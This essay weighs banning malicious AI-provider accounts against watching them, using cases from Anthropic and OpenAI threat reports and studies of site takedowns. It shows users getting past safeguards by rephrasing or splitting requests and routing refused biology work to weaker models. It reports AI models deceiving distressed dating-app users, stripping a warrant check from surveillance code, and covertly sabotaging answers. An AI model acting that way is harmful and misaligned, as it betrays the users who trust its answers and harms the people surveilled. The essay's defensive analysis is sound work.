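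Users also give away secrets because they treat the model as a colleague. One researcher, who was redesigning toxins for a national research programme, wrote quarterly progress reports with Claude. The researcher told Claude to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague, and that instruction was itself informative. Anthropic believes such early insight leaves time for a policy response or, in extreme cases, for the police to act.

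The argument is plausible, but outsiders can't check the comparison with governments, since intelligence agencies don't publish what they know. The argument also supports keeping and reading records more clearly than leaving accounts open. Anthropic concludes from its biology cases that providers need to retain data and verify who their users are, not that they should delay bans. It learned more about the virologists' platform from activity after the ban, but only because the operator came back.

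### Where the intelligence runs out

A provider usually learns less from an open account as time passes. An operator in Bangladesh used a program to produce fake news in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three stories and 15 image descriptions. Anthropic counted at least 1,500 headlines, or about 100 batches. An analyst would have understood the method after a few batches, and later ones would have added little except more fake news to identify.

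Careful actors reveal little from the start. Security Affairs' *OpenAI bans ChatGPT accounts linked to Russian, Chinese cyber ops* reports that the group behind the ScopeCreep malware operation used several temporary ChatGPT accounts, each for one small change to its code. If the user has already abandoned an account, the provider learns nothing by leaving it open. Observation therefore works best on talkative users like the Chinese official, but their stored conversations may also already contain the most information.

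What users type may also be untrue. The Chinese official's reports described 300 operators in one province and more than 50,000 posts on foreign platforms. OpenAI wrote that it could not "prove or disprove all the user's claims", though it matched some of them to public posts. Officials writing for their superiors have a reason to exaggerate, even if they don't expect a foreign company to read the text. Criminals may exaggerate too. OpenAI could not verify records that appeared to show a romance-scam operation in Cambodia making thousands of dollars a day.

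An actor who suspects that the provider is watching could also plant false information, and could easily do so by mentioning the wrong employer or asking about a target of no real interest. Published threat reports don't seem to include a confirmed example, but analysts who were fooled would not have reported a deception. The user who drafted plans for an anti-torpedo weapon posed as an American defence manufacturer, but Anthropic concluded that the user was associated with a Chinese one. That story was probably meant to get past Claude's safeguards, but a hurried analyst might have believed it too. The longer a provider watches, the more chances an actor has to notice and start lying, so evidence from outside the account becomes more important.

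Much of an operation also happens where the provider can't see it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes AI companies as only one part of a larger online ecosystem, and many actors use several models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reported that one Russian operation used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for another company's video model. In the same article, OpenAI confirmed that Anthropic had also flagged an actor that OpenAI had previously disrupted. Each company had presumably seen only part of that actor's work.

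A provider that leaves an account open may still miss the most important part of an operation. A consultant in Mali used Claude to design a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local computers with local models, so Anthropic could see the design work but not whom the security service then monitored. Leaving the consultant's account open would not have changed that unless he returned with a question about a particular person.

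### Other people's data

Observation can also expose people who have done nothing wrong and don't know that the provider has their data. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and showed them Claude's answers as if Kimi had written them. In one ten-day period, Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests, sent through 5,380 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek did something similar to selected customers who used its models through certain programming tools. Anthropic doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers, but it thinks DeepSeek's customers were probably unaware.

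Some of the requests were very sensitive. An engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company revealed internal code and working passwords from several major companies. A DeepSeek customer who handled data from an agency associated with Russia's Ministry of Defence exposed working credentials for a government database. Another person, probably affiliated with the Chinese military, thought they were using Kimi when they submitted surveillance-camera records of an individual, who may never have used an AI model, and asked whether that individual was behaving abnormally.

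A look-back review also exposes whatever these people have already sent. Leaving the accounts open brings in more, nearly 30,000 requests a day in Moonshot's case. The customers can't object, because they think they are dealing with another company. The provider also has a mixed motive, because records of Chinese military surveillance are valuable intelligence that it would stop receiving if it closed the accounts. There is no evidence that Anthropic kept the accounts open for this reason.

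Analysts can limit the intrusion on customers' privacy by starting with metadata and reading conversations only when they need to. Anthropic linked an earlier campaign to Moonshot by matching metadata to the profiles of Moonshot's senior staff, which did not require reading a customer's passwords.

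## How much harm can a watched account do before it is banned?

How much harm a malicious account can do while it stays open depends mainly on what the model is doing for its user. The Chinese official who used ChatGPT to polish a status report on the Takaichi campaign would probably have harmed few people with another week of such help. But an AI agent, meaning a model that runs commands and operates software by itself, can break into a company and copy its customer database in an afternoon, and banning the account afterwards doesn't undo the theft.

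Propaganda usually does its harm slowly. Anthropic grades influence operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from category one, for content confined to a single community on one platform, to category six. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but Anthropic put it in category two because it found no evidence that the content had spread beyond the network's own sites and accounts. A Kenyan operator who ordered political tweets in batches of 50 reached only category one. Another week of observation would mainly have let either operation publish more posts that very few people read.

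Text can still do serious harm when it concerns particular people. One operation, which Anthropic linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group, used Claude to imitate a real activist and chat with his contacts, some of them in Iran. In a Chinese case, Claude refused to write a report for the security services, but the user rephrased the request and got guidance that named ten private citizens for coercive questioning and other forms of "control". One such answer might be enough to get someone detained, so a provider can't assume that an account is safe to watch just because it produces only text.

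### Break-ins that take hours

ShinyHunters is a criminal collective that steals organisations' data and threatens to publish it unless they pay. Anthropic found several groups of suspected affiliates using Claude. One break-in began with a stolen developer token, a string of characters that software accepts in place of a password. About three hours later, the attackers had full administrative control of the victim's cloud environment. If an analyst had flagged the account at six in the evening and waited until morning to decide whether to ban it, the attackers would have had control for most of the night.

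Another affiliate broke into a software company and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attackers then copied more than 2,100 sets of sign-in tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all the work. Each set of tokens could let the attackers into another organisation, so the number of possible victims grew much faster than the number of break-ins.

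Anthropic does not say that it was knowingly watching during either attack, and it doesn't give the date it detected the accounts. The speeds of the attacks therefore indicate how much harm a delay could allow, but they aren't evidence that a decision to wait caused these losses.

Average harm per day would be a misleading measure for this kind of crime, because little may happen while the attackers search for a way in, and then most of the damage may come within an hour. A ban after that hour may not end the break-in, because the affiliates created new credentials inside victims' systems so they could return after the victims changed the stolen ones.

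In the 2025 data extortion case, Anthropic counted at least 17 organisations, including healthcare and emergency services, that one criminal had potentially affected in about a month, or roughly one every two days. After stealing their data, he gave victims 48 to 72 hours to pay a ransom, so a provider that watched for three days might have let a deadline pass before it warned the victim.

A user's existing access, such as to a victim's network or a store of passwords, is probably a better sign of danger than how independently the model works. Several of the most serious break-ins in Anthropic's September 2026 report came from operations in which a person directed every step. This evidence doesn't support a simple rule of banning agents quickly while watching users who type each request themselves.

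### Fraud and weapons work

The network of deceptive dating apps harmed people more gradually. Over two weeks in April 2026, its AI personas talked with at least 25,000 people and sent about 2.36 million messages, or nearly 170,000 a day. Users spent in-app coins on more messages and matches. Some told the personas about a serious illness or acute distress, and Claude stayed in character.

Many of the 25,000 had presumably joined before the two weeks began, so a ban on the first day wouldn't have spared them all, but it would have stopped Claude from deceiving them further. Anthropic has not published what they lost, and does not say whether it knew about the operation during those two weeks or measured the activity later from records. Since each day adds roughly the same amount of harm, a provider could at least estimate how much harm another day of watching such an account would allow,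 which it can't easily do for a break-in.

The weapons cell in Yemen is harder to judge. It was working on a guided rocket, a ballistic missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres, and a set of missiles that included a hypersonic one. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic says it foiled Yemini effort to use its AI chatbot* linked the work to the Houthis, an Iran-backed rebel movement, although Anthropic did not name a group. For most of the project, the cell used Claude to do the work of a team of programmers, and one more day of programming would probably have changed little.

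The rocket test changed that, because the members came back within hours to ask about its apparent failure, and a correct diagnosis could have helped them more than weeks of ordinary coding. Their question was also very valuable intelligence, because it revealed that the cell had launched actual hardware. A provider watching live would have had to decide almost immediately whether to let the model answer. Anthropic doesn't say that anyone was watching, and its safeguards blocked many of the cell's requests but not all of them. It has no evidence that the cell ever fielded a working weapon, but by the time of the ban the cell had built simulation tools that it can keep using without Claude.

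### When the account belongs to a victim

The ShinyHunters affiliates also stole API keys for AI models from the companies they broke into, and used them to run further attacks. They used one key for about three weeks, during which they compromised a French retail chain and continued to attack a non-profit. The French-speaking hacktivist who ran his whole campaign on stolen keys tried to break into 42 organisations in a month and got into at least 14. From one of them he took about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions.

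While a stolen key works, its owner may pay for the attacks and come under suspicion for them. The thief can also sell the key to other criminals.

Anthropic does not say when it realised that these keys had been stolen, so the three weeks and the month may both have passed before it knew. Once a provider knows, it can tell the owner, an option it lacks with an ordinary criminal account. The owner could cancel the key at once, or perhaps agree to leave it working for a few hours under close watch. That agreement would deal with the harm to the owner, but it wouldn't protect the next organisation the thief targets.

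### A ban at the pilot stage

In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account used to build a surveillance platform, either by or for S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean company that sells intelligence tools. The user gave Claude social media posts in batches of about 25 and asked for each author's location, political leaning and demographic group. The platform sorted people in Iran and the Gulf into six such groups, including clerical, military and youth. The user was also preparing more than 255 fake social media accounts.

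A company brochure, which the journalism network Forbidden Stories found in leaked files and reported on in 2023, describes the likely next steps. According to the brochure, S2T's fake accounts could enter private WhatsApp and Telegram groups and collect their member lists. Phishing and taking over people's devices would follow. Anthropic found the project at its pilot stage and saw no evidence that anyone had used those later steps against real targets before the ban. If Anthropic had waited to see whom the platform would target, it might have learned the names of particular dissidents only as the customer began to pursue them.

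The surveillance system in Mali makes the case for early action even clearer. Anthropic banned the consultant who designed it only after the state's intelligence service had deployed it, so the ban stopped his design work but left the surveillance running. Because a surveillance tool can become permanent on the day it is deployed, a ban prevents much more harm before deployment than after.

Even so, the S2T ban came early in the project but may not have come soon after detection. Anthropic does not say how long it knew about the account. S2T may also have continued the work by other means, as it seems to have had a similar product years earlier.

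### Leaving the account open while blocking dangerous help

A provider might try to gather intelligence while preventing harm by keeping the account open but refusing its most dangerous requests. In the closest case to this, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how highly lethal bird flu viruses adapt to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher did all of it on two of the weakest, Sonnet 4 and, after Anthropic retired that model, Haiku 4.5.

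Anthropic estimated that those models gave limited help, mostly clerical work on data analysis and study design, and far less than a stronger model would have given. Meanwhile, Anthropic learned the research plan from the conversations, and the data suggested that the group probably had physical access to the viruses. Anthropic does not assert that the researcher intended any harm.

This is an encouraging model for quiet observation, but nobody appears to have designed it as one. Automatic safeguards pushed the researcher towards the weaker models, and Anthropic doesn't say that analysts knew about the account during those weeks. The judgement that the help was limited also came afterwards. Where one mistake could start a pandemic, a provider would need to be confident beforehand that the help would be limited, and would have a strong reason to ban the account even if it were fairly confident.

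The restriction also has to detect dangerous requests. In the dating-app case, each conversation on its own looked like ordinary role-play and showed no sign of the fraud. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian developer of spying tools, but the safeguards worked less consistently when he divided the work into small, innocent-looking pieces. Two researchers working on venoms and toxins met almost no resistance, because Anthropic built its biological classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop new research on compounds that could become either medicines or poisons.

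A provider that understands an operation could judge which requests to block better than its general classifiers can. For example, it could block all code for the Yemeni cell but still translate its documents, since its analysts would know what the code was for. None of Anthropic's published cases describes restrictions tailored to one watched actor.

When a restriction on Fable worked, Zhipu switched to less protected models. The company had turned public lists of software flaws into hacking puzzles for American models to solve. After the switch, it collected solutions from another American company's leading model and used Opus 4.6 mainly to grade them. The restriction protected Fable's most valuable skills without a ban, but Zhipu still obtained similar material elsewhere. Anthropic could see only part of the new work because most of it was on a competitor's service.

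### Refusals and false answers

An actor can also learn from refusals which requests to disguise, even if he has no idea that an analyst is reading them. Claude objected when the Russian operator of the radio campaign in the Central African Republic asked it to score staff on their political loyalty, so he described the same criteria in neutral terms and carried on. When Claude refused to name real people as militants, he attributed the claims to anonymous sources.

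A single refusal gives a user little warning that he is being watched, unless the model has done the same task for him before. If it wrote attack code for him on Monday and refuses on Tuesday, he may well suspect that someone has noticed him. A provider that starts blocking an account's requests so that it can watch the account safely may therefore stop learning anything useful from it.

A provider could get around this by giving the user answers that look helpful but don't work. *HoneyTrap* (2026) describes a defence that answers ordinary questions normally but delays suspected attackers, gives them vague replies and eventually misdirects them, becoming more deceptive as the signs of an attack grow. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) examines models that respond to harmful requests with convincing fakes. One of its test instructions tells the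 model never to refuse or reveal the deception, because "refusal teaches attackers what doesn't work".

The title of that study points to one drawback of fake answers. People who test a model's safety can mistake a fake harmful answer for a real one, and an analyst reading a watched account could do the same. Fake answers can also be dangerous. A rocket with deliberately faulty guidance may still explode, possibly over people its makers weren't targeting, and bad advice about handling a virus could cause an accident.

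Providers also wrongly suspect some legitimate users. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) tested models on 2,390 conversations from an authorised network-defence competition. The models refused 291 of them, or about one in eight, although every request was legitimate. They refused 30.5 per cent of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2 per cent of equivalent requests without them. A defender who gets a refusal knows to look for help elsewhere. If the models had instead answered those requests with plausible falsehoods, some defenders might have left a network vulnerable while believing they had fixed it.

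Anthropic came close to testing public opinion on this in June 2026, when it released Fable 5. According to the original system card, the document describing the model's tests and safeguards, the model would secretly give less effective help with building advanced AI systems. These safeguards "will not be visible to the user", the card stated (quoted in Willison, 2026). Anthropic planned to use methods such as altering the user's prompt or adjusting the model's internal workings, and expected to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic. It wanted to avoid helping the people most willing to break its ban on using Claude to develop competing models.

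Researchers objected to the policy within hours. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, called it "secret sabotage". Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly available models, was appalled that he could lose access without being told. The objection concerns more than the few people affected, because any user who gets a poor answer from such a model has to wonder whether the model made a mistake or the company intended it.

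Anthropic apologised and made the safeguards visible. In a statement quoted in a second post by Willison (2026), it explained that visible safeguards take longer to build because users can probe them, whereas hidden ones can be aimed more narrowly and catch very few innocent people. It still called its choice to hide the safeguards "the wrong tradeoff". The company told Goldman that, with visible safeguards, users might see more false alarms while it improved the classifiers. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the restrictions themselves remained.

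The revised version of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the current policy. When one of Fable's special classifiers flags a request in the company's apps, a weaker Opus model answers and the user sees which model it was. Software that calls the API receives a refusal and the category of reason for it, unless the developer has chosen to switch automatically to a weaker model. These rules cover topics such as biology and hacking, and they apply to all users.

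They don't directly settle whether Anthropic may deceive an actor it has already identified as malicious. Anthropic's argument for hidden safeguards is stronger in that case, since the target would be a single account and analysts would have reviewed the evidence. No AI provider seems to have published a policy that permits or forbids false answers in that situation. Given the reaction to a measure that affected 0.03 per cent of traffic, a provider would take a considerable risk by secretly giving false answers, because the practice could later come out.

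### Is a provider that watches complicit?

A malicious user deceives the provider until it detects him. After that, the provider knows what he is doing and can stop serving him within minutes. If it keeps serving him, the next victim suffers partly because of that choice. On this argument, the provider shares moral responsibility for the harm even if it hopes to do good with what it learns. The argument does not settle whether the provider is legally liable.

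A provider that quietly observes a malicious account is more involved in the harm than police who watch a suspect, although people sometimes compare the two. Police don't usually supply a burglar's tools, whereas the provider supplies its model throughout the watch. When the model works as an agent, it carries out much of the break-in itself, on computers the provider owns or rents. The provider's share of responsibility seems much smaller when the model is correcting the grammar of a report that the user could have sent anyway.

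The main reply is that a short watch may protect more people than an immediate ban. Suppose a criminal has six accounts, each of which breaks into one organisation every two days, and the provider has found only one. If it bans that account today and needs ten days to find the others, the remaining five will break into 25 organisations. If it instead watches the account for two days, and this leads it to the other five, it can ban all six after they have broken into six organisations, 19 fewer than with the immediate ban.

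That result depends on the live account speeding up the search. If stored records would have led the provider to the other accounts within the same two days, an immediate ban would have meant five break-ins instead of six, and watching the account would have allowed the sixth without any benefit. The provider has to predict whether watching will help when it decides whether to ban, and its investigators may be inclined to overestimate what another day will reveal.

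Some people will object to watching even when it is expected to prevent more harm than it allows. The organisation attacked through the known account never agreed to bear that loss for others' benefit, and the provider could certainly have prevented it, whereas sparing the other 19 is only a forecast. This objection is strongest when the harm is severe and permanent, such as the theft of medical records, and much weaker when the likely victim is a reader who scrolls past a fake news story.

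The provider can weaken the objection by warning the people at risk. Anthropic contacted victims in the ShinyHunters cases and during its ten-day response to the Chinese espionage campaign. A company that knows an attacker has its token can cancel it, and the provider may still learn from what the attacker does next. Warnings can also alert the attacker, whose access suddenly stops working. But a provider that withholds a warning so that it can keep watching is using the victim's ignorance as well as the attacker's, which is much harder to defend than taking a few hours to act.

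## Does a ban stop the people behind the account?

A ban reliably stops an actor from using the closed accounts, but the actor often carries on. Specialists call it recidivism when a banned actor returns to the same service under new accounts, and displacement when the actor switches to another company's model or to one on its own computers. An actor may also keep using software it finished before the ban. These outcomes can happen together, or the actor may stop.

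The choice between banning an actor and watching it depends partly on whether the actor is likely to return after a ban. If it is, a ban loses the provider less intelligence but also prevents less harm.

### Actors who seem to stop

A provider can't easily show that an actor has stopped, because it sees only an absence of activity it can link to that actor. The North Korean group that lost two Claude accounts before sending a prompt abandoned its other two, and Anthropic has not described a return. The group may have given up on Claude, gone to another company, or opened new accounts that nobody has connected with it. Anthropic's records would look the same in each case.

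The best evidence that some people stop comes from website closures, where outside researchers could count visitors and posts. It mainly concerns casual users and small operators, who had less reason to persist than a spy service does.

### The virologists' platform

The fullest published account of what happens after a ban concerns the platform that served virologists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. The grant application that Anthropic's classifier blocked in May 2026 proposed gain-of-function research on the chikungunya virus. Such research alters an organism to give it new or stronger properties, in this case the ability to spread and to escape the immune system. It can help people develop vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous.

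Anthropic traced the application to the platform. The platform hid the researchers' requests behind a zero-retention service, but its developers did their own work with Claude outside that service, through resellers and accounts with invented identities. In that work, they described academic researchers as customers who disliked having their requests blocked. To keep those customers happy, the developers had built a fallback that used a competitor's model for requests Claude would refuse.

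Anthropic banned all the associated accounts, worked with partners to take down the relay networks that had routed traffic around its regional blocks, and informed the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator still regained access within days. Within weeks it was developing the platform from ordinary consumer subscriptions under new identities, while the researchers continued to reach Claude through partner services with zero data retention.

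Investigators learned more from the activity after the ban. The developer had changed the service to send biology requests to more permissive models, and had written a test to run before release. The test sent the service requests that Claude normally rejects, and failed if any of them reached Claude. The operator was therefore deliberately keeping its riskiest traffic away from Anthropic. Claude wrote much of this code because the developer described the problem as a model that refused too many legitimate requests.

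The chikungunya research had also advanced, and Claude was now helping to edit its results. Anthropic inferred that the project had gone beyond a request for funding. The documents described the changes to the virus mostly as losses of function.

This case is good evidence that a provider can still observe an actor after a ban. The operator wanted Claude enough to come back, and its developers talked as freely as before. The case doesn't show that banning produced more intelligence than watching would have, since Anthropic might have learned the same things by leaving the original accounts open. Claude was also helping the operator while the operator revealed its plans. Refusals had started moving the biology requests towards other models before the ban, since the fallback already existed, so the ban alone didn't cause that move.

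### Replacement accounts

An actor with spare accounts may lose very little from a large ban. Alibaba's distillation campaign averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day between May and July 2026, and peaked at nearly 3 million in a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned its first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, the campaign quickly moved to a second. At the average rate, a full day's interruption would have reduced Alibaba's total for the period by only about 1 per cent. Anthropic has not published the traffic before and after the ban, so the real loss may have been larger.

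Small operations can also keep spare accounts. A person in Bangladesh who automated fake news for rural supporters of the Awami League, a party that had lost power, rotated through 29 Claude accounts to get around usage limits and detection. The accounts may all have been open at once, so the rotation isn't evidence of earlier bans. Closing one account would have removed only one of the 29. Anthropic banned the accounts it associated with the operation and expects the operator to try again.

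An actor that returns after a ban may also change its methods. In 2024 OpenAI banned a Russian operation it called Stop News, apparently run by a marketing company, that published propaganda on websites posing as news outlets in Africa and Britain. Nimmo and colleagues reported in October 2025 that the operation had returned to ChatGPT and was writing for the same supposed outlets. It had previously made an unusually large number of images, but now it made few and mainly wrote text, including scripts for short videos. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference, had also noticed a steep fall in the operation's AI-generated images after OpenAI and Meta published reports about it.

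The operation's reach after its return was limited but not negligible. Its main X account for Africa had 172 followers, while its most popular TikTok video drew 63,300 views. OpenAI also lowered the operation's rating on the Breakout Scale from category three to category two because new research showed that the partnerships with British websites that had earned it the higher rating were probably fictional. The lower rating was therefore not an effect of the ban.

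According to Nimmo and colleagues, large scam centres also very often try to restart after a disruption, with some of their habits changed.

### Moving to another model

Published cases show many actors using several companies' models, but they seldom show that a ban made them switch. OpenAI disrupted an influence operation it called A2Z in 2024, and Anthropic described one by the same actor in March 2025. The dates fit a move from ChatGPT to Claude after the ban, but the actor could have been using both all along. Nimmo and colleagues credited Anthropic's published report with enabling OpenAI to connect the two operations.

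The Kenyan case is similarly ambiguous. After OpenAI tipped it off about an actor that had returned to ChatGPT, Anthropic found the operator who ordered political tweets in batches of 50. The actor had apparently returned to ChatGPT while still using Claude, or started using Claude while still using ChatGPT. Returning after a ban and moving to another provider may therefore both be part of a habit of using several providers.

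Some actors already have another model running before they are banned. The Chinese researcher who built software for suppressing Taiwan's air defences also ran a model on an internal network and had connected the software to it. Losing Claude would have slowed further development, but the software would still have had a model to use. After ChatGPT refused to plan the campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the operators went ahead without its help, months before OpenAI reported banning the account.

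Yet actors who could use a local model often don't. The two groups in OpenAI's June 2026 report were probably Chinese and could have used Chinese models, but they wrote their posts about American technology policy with ChatGPT, which required them to disguise their location. OpenAI could not determine why. Perhaps ChatGPT wrote more convincing English, or perhaps the staff just preferred it. Actors who disguise their location to use a model presumably expect some benefit from it, and a ban that forces them onto their second choice takes away at least part of that benefit.

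Displacement can also increase the danger if the substitute has weaker safeguards. The virologists' platform sent its most sensitive requests to whichever models would answer them. Anthropic was then no longer helping with those requests, but it also couldn't read them, so a competitor would have had to notice the problem on its own.

### What the actor has already built

Lakana 360, the Malian intelligence service's surveillance system, is the clearest case of work that survived a ban. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls from all three national mobile networks, can recognise a speaker who changes SIM cards, and flags people who use encryption. It writes an intelligence dossier on any phone number an officer enters. Claude removed the warrant requirement from the dossier component at the request of the consultant who designed the system, although Malian law requires a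 court order for some of the records.

After Anthropic banned the consultant, the system kept running on its local models. The ban may matter more when the mobile networks change or something breaks, because he can no longer ask Claude to repair the code. But he could ask another model, and the service can keep using the existing version in the meantime. The Yemeni weapons cell likewise kept its offline simulation tools.

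Content finished before a ban can also be published after it. The Bangladeshi operator had a second program that scheduled videos on YouTube at least a month ahead, so videos made before the ban could have kept appearing for weeks unless YouTube removed them. Anthropic shared indicators with the platforms that distributed the videos, which was probably the only way to stop those already scheduled.

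Alibaba still has the answers it collected and used to help train versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 of its Qwen models. Closing its accounts could not remove what those models had learned.

A ban sometimes stops only the supply of new text. OpenAI banned a small, probably Chinese network of ChatGPT accounts that wrote posts attacking the president of the Philippines and pro-democracy activists from Hong Kong. Nimmo and colleagues noted that the Philippine news site Philstar later found some of the network's X accounts still operating. X had to deal with those accounts itself.

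### What a ban teaches, and how to recognise a returning actor

A banned user learns that the provider noticed something, but usually not what. An actor with many accounts can learn more by comparing the accounts that were closed with those that were not. Closing one account every few days gives the actor a series of comparisons, whereas closing all the known accounts together gives only one. This favours identifying the actor's accounts before closing any, provided that the delay does not allow serious harm.

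Some actors study enforcement systematically. In one of the Chinese operations that OpenAI described in June 2026, staff wrote a report on keeping Facebook accounts active. It recommended keeping backup accounts and separating the work of different accounts so that Facebook would not notice the coordination. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic investigated automated a similar process for its malware. Its AI agents checked whether security products recognised the malware and rebuilt it until the products no longer did. Account bans give slower and vaguer feedback than an antivirus program, but a persistent actor can still learn from them how to avoid detection.

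Actors also learn from what companies and the public say about them. One Cambodian scam operation told ChatGPT to leave out long dashes after people online had spent months discussing them as a sign of AI writing. VIGINUM linked the fall in Stop News's images to the published reports rather than the bans. Even when a provider announces a ban, it can therefore limit what actors learn by withholding some details of how it caught them.

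Actors can replace an email address, phone number or payment card far more easily than they can change how they work. The Bangladeshi operator's program always requested the same batch of headlines, stories and image descriptions, and new accounts running it would make the same requests. An operator linked to the United Arab Emirates government used one file of instructions in hundreds of sessions. In many of its influence cases, Anthropic built systems to detect such patterns of behaviour so that it could recognise the actor's next accounts.

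A behavioural match can still point to the wrong person. The Kenyan operator used the same template, word for word, to advertise shops. At least four people in an Iranian opposition network followed the same written playbook without sharing accounts or visibly coordinating. A provider that looked only for the template might ban an ordinary marketing agency or mistake several people for one. When an X account in one of OpenAI's June 2026 cases shared images that an earlier Chinese operation had used, OpenAI sensibly concluded that the overlap was not enough to establish a connection.

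Behavioural detection also depends on the provider seeing what users do, and zero data retention hides much of that. The virologists kept using zero-retention services after the ban, so Anthropic could probably see more activity from the platform's returning developers than from its scientists.

Once the provider recognises a returning actor, it must again choose between banning the new accounts and watching them. It usually has less to gain from watching, because it already knows something about who the actor is and how it operates. Watching may still reveal a changed plan, as it did with the platform's new accounts.

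### Closures of attack-for-hire websites

Researchers have measured the effects of closing other online services much more carefully. Some of the best studies are of websites that sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or internet connection with traffic until it is unusable. Customers need little skill and can subscribe for a few dollars a month.

In December 2018 the FBI took down 15 sites that sold DDoS attacks. In *DDoS Hide & Seek* (2019), Kopp, Santanna and colleagues examined five months of traffic at two internet providers and a major internet exchange, where networks connect to one another. They also bought attacks on their own equipment to learn what such traffic looked like. The closures reduced attack traffic only temporarily, and one of the sites soon reopened at a new address.

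Police in several countries tried again on a larger scale. They seized 49 web domains in December 2022, which took about half of the working sites offline, and another 13 in May 2023. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured the results in *Assessing the Aftermath*. The police redirected the seized domains to a page the researchers hosted, so the researchers could count the visitors who still arrived. After removing automated traffic, they analysed the remaining 1.8 million visits, along with millions of attack records and discussions among customers and operators.

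Over half of the sites from the first seizure came back, after a median of one day, and all those from the second came back, after a median of two. But the new domains had 80 to 90 per cent less traffic than the old ones, even though the sites looked much the same. The first seizure cut attacks worldwide by 20 to 40 per cent, while the second had little visible effect. The overall reduction lasted about six weeks at most.

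If attacks had stayed 20 to 40 per cent lower for all six weeks, the operation would have prevented about as many attacks as normally occur in 8 to 17 days. That is a modest result for an international operation with several arrests, though it still matters to the victims spared. Vu and colleagues also found signs of a cumulative effect, as users came to feel less safe and some operators left the business.

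A site can return before its customers do. For AI providers, this means that a report of a banned actor coming back within days doesn't show how much of its former activity it recovered. The comparison with these sites fits proxy resellers best, because they also have customers who must find them again and trust them. A spy using Claude has no customers to lose and can resume work as soon as they open a new account. The police also had powers that an AI provider lacks, including arrest.

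One cheaper measure worked for longer. From December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought search advertisements warning people in the UK that such attacks were illegal. The campaign cost a few thousand pounds. While it ran, attacks on British targets stopped growing, but attacks elsewhere increased. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements ended. Warnings may deter a curious teenager who misuses an AI model for hacking, but there is little reason to expect them to deter a foreign intelligence service.

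### The attempt to close Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms is an online forum whose members organise harassment of people, some of whom have killed themselves. In August 2022, a Canadian transgender activist whom members had targeted started a campaign for technology companies to drop the forum. Cloudflare, which protected it against denial-of-service attacks, ended its service 12 days later. Other companies followed, and the forum was completely offline for about a week in September and about a week in October.

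For *No Easy Way Out* (2023), Vu, Hutchings and Anderson collected the forum's entire public history since 2013, about 10.1 million posts by 59,000 active users. They compared activity before and after the disruption, and followed the forum's Telegram channels and main rival to see where people went. Some discussion moved to Telegram during the outages. Users quickly returned once the forum was stable again, but posts, active users and traffic all settled at about half their earlier level. Roughly 87 per cent of casual users left, compared with about half of the core members. The data end in December 2022, about two months after the last complete outage, so they can't show whether the reduction lasted.

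This suggests that a ban works better on people who are less committed to what they are doing. A provider could expect a similar difference between someone who tries a scam script once and an organized group with funding. The exact percentages don't carry over, because forum members have less reason to stay once casual users leave, while an AI user doesn't need anyone else on the service.

The administrator of Kiwi Farms controlled the forum's content and could restore it on new infrastructure, much as Mali's intelligence service can keep running Lakana 360. An actor that depends on Claude for each new piece of work is easier to interrupt. But an AI user can spread work across dozens of accounts that outsiders never see, whereas Kiwi Farms needed one public address that its members could find.

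Vu and colleagues also summarise research on social media bans, which often reduced activity on the original platform but sometimes drove users to more extreme sites. In one study, Facebook's delayed removal of content had little effect because people engage with a post for only a short time. The same may be true of AI-written propaganda. If a provider watches an influence operation for a month before banning it, the ban will do nothing about posts people have already read.

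### AlphaBay and Hansa

In 2017, police closed AlphaBay, an illegal online market, while Dutch police secretly controlled and monitored another called Hansa. The operation combined a ban with observation, because the closure pushed many AlphaBay users to Hansa, where the police could watch them.

Vu and colleagues recount that police also used old records to find Hansa's server after it moved from the Netherlands to Lithuania. Investigators traced it through a payment from a Bitcoin address in the old server's logs. An AI provider can similarly recognize a banned actor who reuses a payment card or server that appears in its stored records.

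An AI provider might copy the main idea of the Hansa operation by banning most of an actor's accounts and leaving one open, or by closing one reseller while watching another. Alibaba's traffic did move from a banned pool to a second one, though Anthropic has not said that it was already watching the second pool. But a provider can't control where a banned actor goes. AlphaBay's buyers and sellers tended to gather in the same place because they needed to find each other again, whereas a banned AI user can go to a competitor or download a model and work alone. The police could watch Hansa because they had taken it over, and no AI company has that access to its rivals' systems.

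Vu and colleagues point out that services under police control raise questions about entrapment and about harm that the operation itself causes. A provider that steered banned users towards an account it was watching would face similar questions, and would also be supplying the model. For the 2022 seizures, the National Crime Agency instead set up fake attack-for-hire sites that let people register and then warned them about the law, to make customers distrust the whole market. The agency disclosed the decoys in March 2023.

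### The missing measurement

No published study appears to measure how much banning AI users reduces their harmful output, or for how long. Providers publish the number of accounts they ban and sometimes mention that an actor returned, but this information doesn't show the size of the effect.

Suppose an operation uses one provider's model to produce 1,000 fake posts a week. After a ban, it produces nothing for a week, then 600 posts a week with another provider's model. In the ten weeks after the ban, it publishes 5,400 posts instead of 10,000, a fall of 46 per cent. The first provider would see a fall of 100 per cent in its own records, while a researcher who checked only whether the operation still existed might conclude that the ban had failed.

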